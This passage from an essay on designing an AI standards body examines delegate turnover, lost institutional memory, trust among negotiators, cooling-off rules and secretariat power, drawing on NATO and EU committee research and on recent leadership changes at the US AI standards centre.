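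Chairs should serve for longer than a month, because a company that chaired the body for one month could delay a rival's proposal but couldn't steer a standard through drafting and comment. A one-year term gives a chair time to become competent, but also to do more damage. The example body could limit the post to its experts and institutes and have each chair serve as deputy for the year before taking over. Any four delegates should also be able to put an item on the agenda without the chair's consent, because otherwise the chair could block a proposal under any voting rule by keeping it from a vote.

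## Keeping knowledge when delegates leave

Staggered terms keep some experienced delegates on the body, but only if people serve out their terms. Some leave early because they resign, are promoted or join a rival. If 30 percent of the example body's 15 delegates leave each year, however long they have served, about 7 of the original group remain after two years (15 × 0.7 × 0.7) and about 5 after three.

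### What leaves with a delegate

Technical knowledge is the easiest kind to replace, because people outside the body have it too. If the specialist on pathogen tests leaves, a university or a developer can supply another, who may know newer methods.

The reasons behind a compromise are harder to replace. Suppose a test procedure gives a model five attempts at each task. The drafters wanted 20 but settled for five because small developers couldn't pay for more. Three years later, computing costs a quarter as much, so 20 attempts cost what five did. If nobody remembers the bargain, newcomers may assume the number five had a scientific basis and keep it.

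The table shows the chance that everyone who knew such a reason has left, if each delegate has a 30 percent chance of leaving each year, independently of the others.

| Delegates who knew the reason | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 66% |
| 3 | 13% | 28% |
| 5 | 3% | 12% |

The figures for three and five delegates are probably too low. People who worked on something together often leave together, for example when a company closes a team or a new government replaces its officials.

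When delegates leave, the body loses trusted relationships faster than it loses people. Fifteen delegates form 105 pairs. The seven who remain after two years form only 21 of those pairs, so the body has lost about half its original delegates but four-fifths of the relationships between them. The five who remain after three years form 10 pairs. A delegate who would accept an old colleague's word on a trade between two standards may want a written promise from a new delegate, or may not trade at all.

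### Why NATO officials avoid the lessons database

NATO has the same problem on a larger scale because its officials move on about every three years. For a 2018 book on the alliance's institutional memory of its failures, the political scientist Heidi Hardt interviewed 120 senior NATO figures, including ambassadors, military representatives and assistant secretaries general.

NATO has an office for collecting lessons, an online database and a rule that everybody should contribute. Hardt (2018) reports in *Lessons Learned, Lessons Forgotten?* that senior officials deliberately avoided this system because they could lose their jobs or damage relations between allies by writing down which country had made a mistake. Those who had to write reports left out whatever they expected their superiors to delete. The finished reports dealt mostly with tactical details, and few senior people read them.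 Hardt told UCI (2018), her university, that some officials didn't know they were supposed to contribute, and others used the office's existence as an excuse not to.

NATO officials passed on their lessons in private phone calls, in the cafeteria, during crisis exercises and in unofficial papers that didn't need the approval of 29 governments. They remembered a good deal. For example, about one in three interviewees named decisions that had led to high civilian casualties in Afghanistan as strategic errors. But a few veterans held most of this knowledge, and NATO makes its officials retire at 65. Most departing officials had no duty to brief a successor. NATO also left some posts empty for months to save money, so a new official might have nobody to ask.

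*Speak No Evil*, a chapter of Hardt's book, describes an experiment she also ran with these officials. They were less willing to record or share a strategic error if the United States had described it as an error, and slightly more willing if NATO's own secretariat had. In an AI body, if the largest developer or the American government announces that a test has failed, other delegates may keep quiet to avoid taking sides. The secretariat should therefore open the inquiry after an incident.

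Interviews can show why officials preferred informal channels, but not whether those channels prevented mistakes. But Jörg Noll and Sebastiaan Rietjens, like Hardt, have questioned the formal channels, according to a study of NATO's lessons from Afghanistan published by Harvard's Belfer Center.

Delegates to an AI body would have even more reason to be careful about what they write, because customers, competitors and the Federal Trade Commission might all want to read it. The body should expect delegates to leave the most useful lessons out of any document with their names on it.

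### Trust among people who meet every week

The ambassadors of EU countries meet at least weekly in a committee called COREPER, which prepares the decisions that ministers take. Lewis (2000) describes negotiation there as based on close trust, responsiveness to each other's problems and a habit of looking for consensus. Delegates also practise what he calls diffuse reciprocity: they do favours without demanding an immediate return, because they expect to need favours themselves some day.

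In *The Janus Face of Brussels*, Lewis (2005) used interviews and a case study of a disputed directive on EU citizenship to examine whether serving on the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU changes its members. He concludes that the ambassadors come to follow shared rules about what counts as a proper argument, which restrains how hard they push. They still represent their countries, but they also become loyal to the group's way of working.

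According to *The Janus Face of Brussels*, this depends on a crowded agenda of important issues and on insulation from politics at home. An AI body might have neither. Delegates who met four times a year would see each other 12 times in a three-year term, while COREPER's ambassadors would meet well over 100 times. A company delegate who has to clear every sentence with the legal department isn't insulated from their employer. Fortnightly video calls between meetings would help with the first problem, and a company could address the second by letting its delegate settle technical details without approval.

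The effect of turnover on such a group depends on why its members behave well. In *Playing the Brussels game*, a study of EU working groups on foreign policy, Juncos and Pomorska (2006) argue that delegates follow the group's code of conduct mainly as a strategy to protect their credibility. If they are right, a newcomer can learn the code in a few weeks from a colleague who explains what works. If delegates have to absorb it through long contact, as Lewis's account suggests, replacing a third of them every year could erode it.

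Favours may go unreturned when delegates leave. Suppose an institute's delegate concedes a point to a small developer's delegate in March and expects help in October. If the developer's delegate leaves in June, the successor may never have heard of the favour. Departing delegates could list what they owe and are owed in a private note to their successors, though a successor might not feel bound to return the favours.

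Close trust also has a drawback. Delegates who have dinner together every month may hesitate to expose a failure at a friend's company, and the public would never learn about it. This is one reason to leave findings about violations to outside auditors.

### What newcomers bring

Turnover can add knowledge as well as destroy it, so a body can benefit from changing some of its delegates. James March's simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) shows how a group can know more because some of its members are new.

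March imagined a world with 30 facts, each either true or false. Fifty people start with a random view, or no view, on each fact. The organisation has official positions on the facts, which March called its code. In every round, people adopt some of the official positions, and the organisation adopts positions from members whose views are correct on more facts than the code is.

In March's model, everybody eventually comes to agree. Learning then stops, and any errors in the shared view remain because nobody is left who could correct them. March then replaced some members at random in each round with newcomers who held random views. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but moderate turnover could still improve the organisation's knowledge because the newcomers disagreed with the shared view. Turnover helped most where people adopted the official view quickly.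 It also helped when the facts themselves changed occasionally, since an organisation without newcomers fell steadily further behind.

Suppose the organisation is right about 24 of the 30 facts. A newcomer with random views is right about 10, so the organisation learns nothing from them. Suppose the newcomer later adopts 28 official positions but keeps their own view on two facts that the organisation has wrong. If they are right about even one of the two, they know 25 facts, and the organisation begins to learn from them. If they had adopted every official position on the first day, they would have had nothing to add.

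After three months, when new delegates understand the rules but aren't yet used to them, a standards body's secretariat could ask each of them which requirements seem pointless. Some of their answers will be wrong because they don't know the history, but one of them might notice that the pathogen test could use 20 attempts instead of five.

March's model leaves out most of what makes setting standards difficult. It assumes that every question has a right answer, that nobody gains from a wrong one, and that the organisation can tell who knows more. In an AI body, a newcomer who objects to a test may have spotted a flaw in it or may work for a company that failed it. The model is more useful for questions about how to measure a capability than for questions about how much risk to accept.

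It also assumes that the organisation's code stays intact whenever someone leaves. At NATO, much of the alliance's knowledge was lost when the people who held it left. Turnover is therefore likely to help an AI body only if it has good records or permanent staff to preserve knowledge that newcomers can correct.

### When a delegate joins a rival

Some delegates leave their employer but return to the same meetings for a competitor. *Social Capital for Hire?* (Dokko and Rosenkopf, 2010) tested whether their influence moves with them. The study examined the committees that wrote standards for American mobile phones between 1991 and 2000. It used patent records and sign-in sheets covering 936 meetings and 2,187 people to count 301 moves between companies.

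They scored each person by how often that person had attended meetings with others, and gave each company a similar score from 0 to 100. They measured a company's influence by how many official projects contained its patented technology and how many draft standards its employees edited. Each company had one vote however many people it sent, so any extra influence had to come from something other than votes.

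Companies that hired well-connected delegates became better connected themselves, and better-connected companies had more influence. A new hire with a connection score of 40 raised the company's score by about 2.4 points, compared with an average of 9.7. Companies that already sent several people to each meeting gained less. One interviewee who had recently changed jobs said his new employer knew he had the contacts to get favourable standards adopted.

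A company that lost a delegate didn't necessarily lose influence. The delegate may still talk to former colleagues, and a company with several delegates can rely on the others. The loss was clearer when an editor left, because editors kept the post when they changed employer. About 6.3 percent of the people who moved were editors, compared with 2.7 percent of those who stayed.

Dokko and Rosenkopf can't rule out every other explanation. A company that was about to push harder for its technology might have hired a well-connected engineer as part of that effort. Two people who sat in the same meeting may also have disliked each other, and the average meeting had 26 people. The records on editors cover only three years and those on patents only five.

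The study's main result would matter less in the 15-vote example body than in a large one. The study covered 186 companies spread over 11 subcommittees, so a hire could introduce a company to people it rarely met. In the example body, every delegate already knows the other 14. A developer that hired a rival's delegate would mainly gain inside information, such as which concession the rival would accept and which safeguards it struggled to build. Contacts would matter more in working groups with dozens of members.

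The body can't stop delegates from changing employers. California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor. But the body's charter could impose a cooling-off period of, say, six months before a former delegate speaks for a new employer on any standard they had worked on for the old one. The delegate could still take the job at once and work on other standards.

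A six-month wait would do the body fairly little harm. If 30 percent of the eight company delegates leave each year, and half of them go to a rival that wants to send them back, the wait would apply to 1.2 people a year. An average of 0.6 people would be sitting out at any time. The wait would be harder on a small developer with only one safety specialist than on a company with 50, so the charter could allow the small developer to send a substitute from outside the company.

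After a six-month cooling-off period, a delegate's knowledge of negotiating positions may be out of date, but they will still remember how a model's safeguards can be beaten. To keep delegates from taking that information to a competitor, companies should send detailed incident reports and test results to the secretariat, and delegates should receive only summaries that leave out company names and technical weaknesses. Members would then have to vote on evidence they had not seen in full. The independent experts could check the summaries against the originals, provided they observed a longer cooling-off period.

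If an editor joins another company, the post should return to the working group, which can reappoint the same person if nobody objects. Otherwise a developer could gain control of a draft by hiring its editor.

### Changes at the top of the American testing institute

In 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had three heads in about four months. Collin Burns, its first choice of director, lasted less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Mullick's *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (2026). Arvind Raman, who leads the centre's parent institute, NIST, then became acting director as well. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its head only two weeks earlier.

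In early November Raman was still the centre's acting director. The government had by then renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre had also lost other staff and stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

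Nobody has shown that the changes in leadership stopped the publications. The centre also has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the White House was taking a closer interest in its work. Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence, while others feared that politics would influence its findings.

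The technical staff probably know more about the centre's work than a director who stays for three months. Moving three senior officials could therefore do more damage than Fall's resignation, unless those officials keep working with the people who run the tests.

If the American institute had held a seat in the example body and always sent its director, three people would have filled that seat between April and July. Each would have needed to learn the drafts and meet the other delegates, and no handover plan helps when a director leaves within days. A charter could ask each institute to send a senior technical official who stays when the leadership changes. An official with little access to the director may be unable to commit the institute to anything, so the director should give the delegate written authority in advance, and each new director should confirm or change it within a month.

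### What the remedies cost

The table gives rough estimates for the example body, assuming four or five delegates leave each year. A full-time employee works about 45 weeks a year.

| Remedy | Working time per year | What it mainly preserves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit notes and a one-week handover | 11 weeks | Contacts and unfinished bargains | Hardt's interviews |
| Written reasons and dissents | 10 weeks | Why members chose a rule | Weak, since few NATO officials read the reports |
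| Reviews after failures | 24 weeks | What went wrong | Mixed, since NATO's authors censored themselves |
| A deputy for every delegate | 60 weeks | Relationships and technical detail | Dokko and Rosenkopf's data, in part |
| A permanent secretariat of six | 270 weeks | All of these, if staff stay | Hardt's experiment, with a small effect |

Handovers take so little effort that a body should require them. Hardt recommends a week's overlap and an exit document. The newcomers she interviewed most valued learning whom to contact, so a good exit document might list ten people and say in a sentence what each cares about. When a delegate's departure date is known, the body should also require the member to fill the seat before the delegate leaves. In *Book Talk* (2021), Hardt adds that contracts should last at least five years, the term already suggested for the independent experts.

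Deputies cost more, but they are the best protection against a sudden departure. In Dokko and Rosenkopf's data, companies that sent several people to meetings lost fewer connections when one left, although this didn't consistently protect their influence. A deputy who only reads the minutes would be little use, so each one should attend several meetings a year and take over part of the drafting. The independent experts' deputies could be the substitutes already chosen in case of a conflict of interest.

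Written reasons are useful only if someone reads them at the right time. NATO officials had to look for reports themselves, and few did. An AI body could attach a short explanation to each clause, and the secretariat would send both out whenever the clause came up for review. For the pathogen test, the explanation might read: "The test uses five attempts because small developers could not afford 20. This number should be reconsidered if computing costs halve." Members who voted against a clause should write their own dissent, since those who voted for it have little incentive to describe the objection well.

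Failures need a written account longer than a sentence. If a certified model helps an attacker despite passing every test, two outsiders and a member of the secretariat could spend several weeks finding out why the tests missed the problem. The companies could correct factual errors and ask for dangerous details to be left out, but they should not be able to delete conclusions, or the writers would start censoring themselves, as NATO's did.

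### How much to write down

A complete transcript would preserve the most knowledge, but only of what delegates were willing to say on the record. A developer's delegate might admit informally that the company can't meet a deadline, and a good compromise may depend on that admission. In a transcribed meeting, the delegate would more likely say that the deadline lacked scientific support, so the body's record would give a false reason for the objection.

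The body would do better to keep different records for different readers. It could publish the votes, the reasons for each clause and the dissents. The minutes could describe the arguments without naming who made them. Exit notes would go only to the departing delegate's successor. Delegates should know that a court or an investigator might still obtain any of these records, including the exit notes.

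Hardt recommends anonymous reporting, which is harder to arrange in a small body than at NATO. If only three companies have tested a certain kind of agent, the other members can easily guess who reported a problem with it. Accepting reports from engineers at every member company, as well as from the 15 delegates, would increase the number of possible reporters. The secretariat could also release reports in batches every six months, except when a danger is urgent.

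### When the secretariat knows more than the members

Long-serving secretariat staff can tell a new delegate whom to call and what not to say, which no written record can do. Hardt (2017) finds that NATO's secretariat supports the informal exchanges through which officials learn about past errors. A secretariat of six people at $250,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, about half of the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025.

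Such a secretariat would also become powerful. If 30 percent of delegates leave each year, the chance that any of the original 15 remain after ten years is about 35 percent. A staff member could then say that the body had already tried an idea and that the idea had failed, and probably no delegate could disagree. Staff would also write the first drafts, which would give them some of a proposer's advantage, and choose which incidents go on the agenda. They might use this power out of caution or habit, without favouring any company.

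Replacing the staff every three years would prevent this, but the body would lose the knowledge they are there to keep. The staff's power is easier to limit if members can check what the staff tell them. All delegates should have access to the written reasons and dissents, and any draft from the secretariat should include at least one serious alternative. The rule that any four delegates can add an item to the agenda would limit the staff as well as the chair.

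The head of the secretariat has more influence than the other staff and could serve a single six-year term while they stay on. An outside committee could appoint the head, so that the head wouldn't owe the job to the largest companies. Developers may offer to lend employees to the secretariat for free, and a body short of money will be tempted to accept. It should refuse them for any job that involves writing drafts or reading confidential reports, because they will go back to the developer knowing what every other member told the body.
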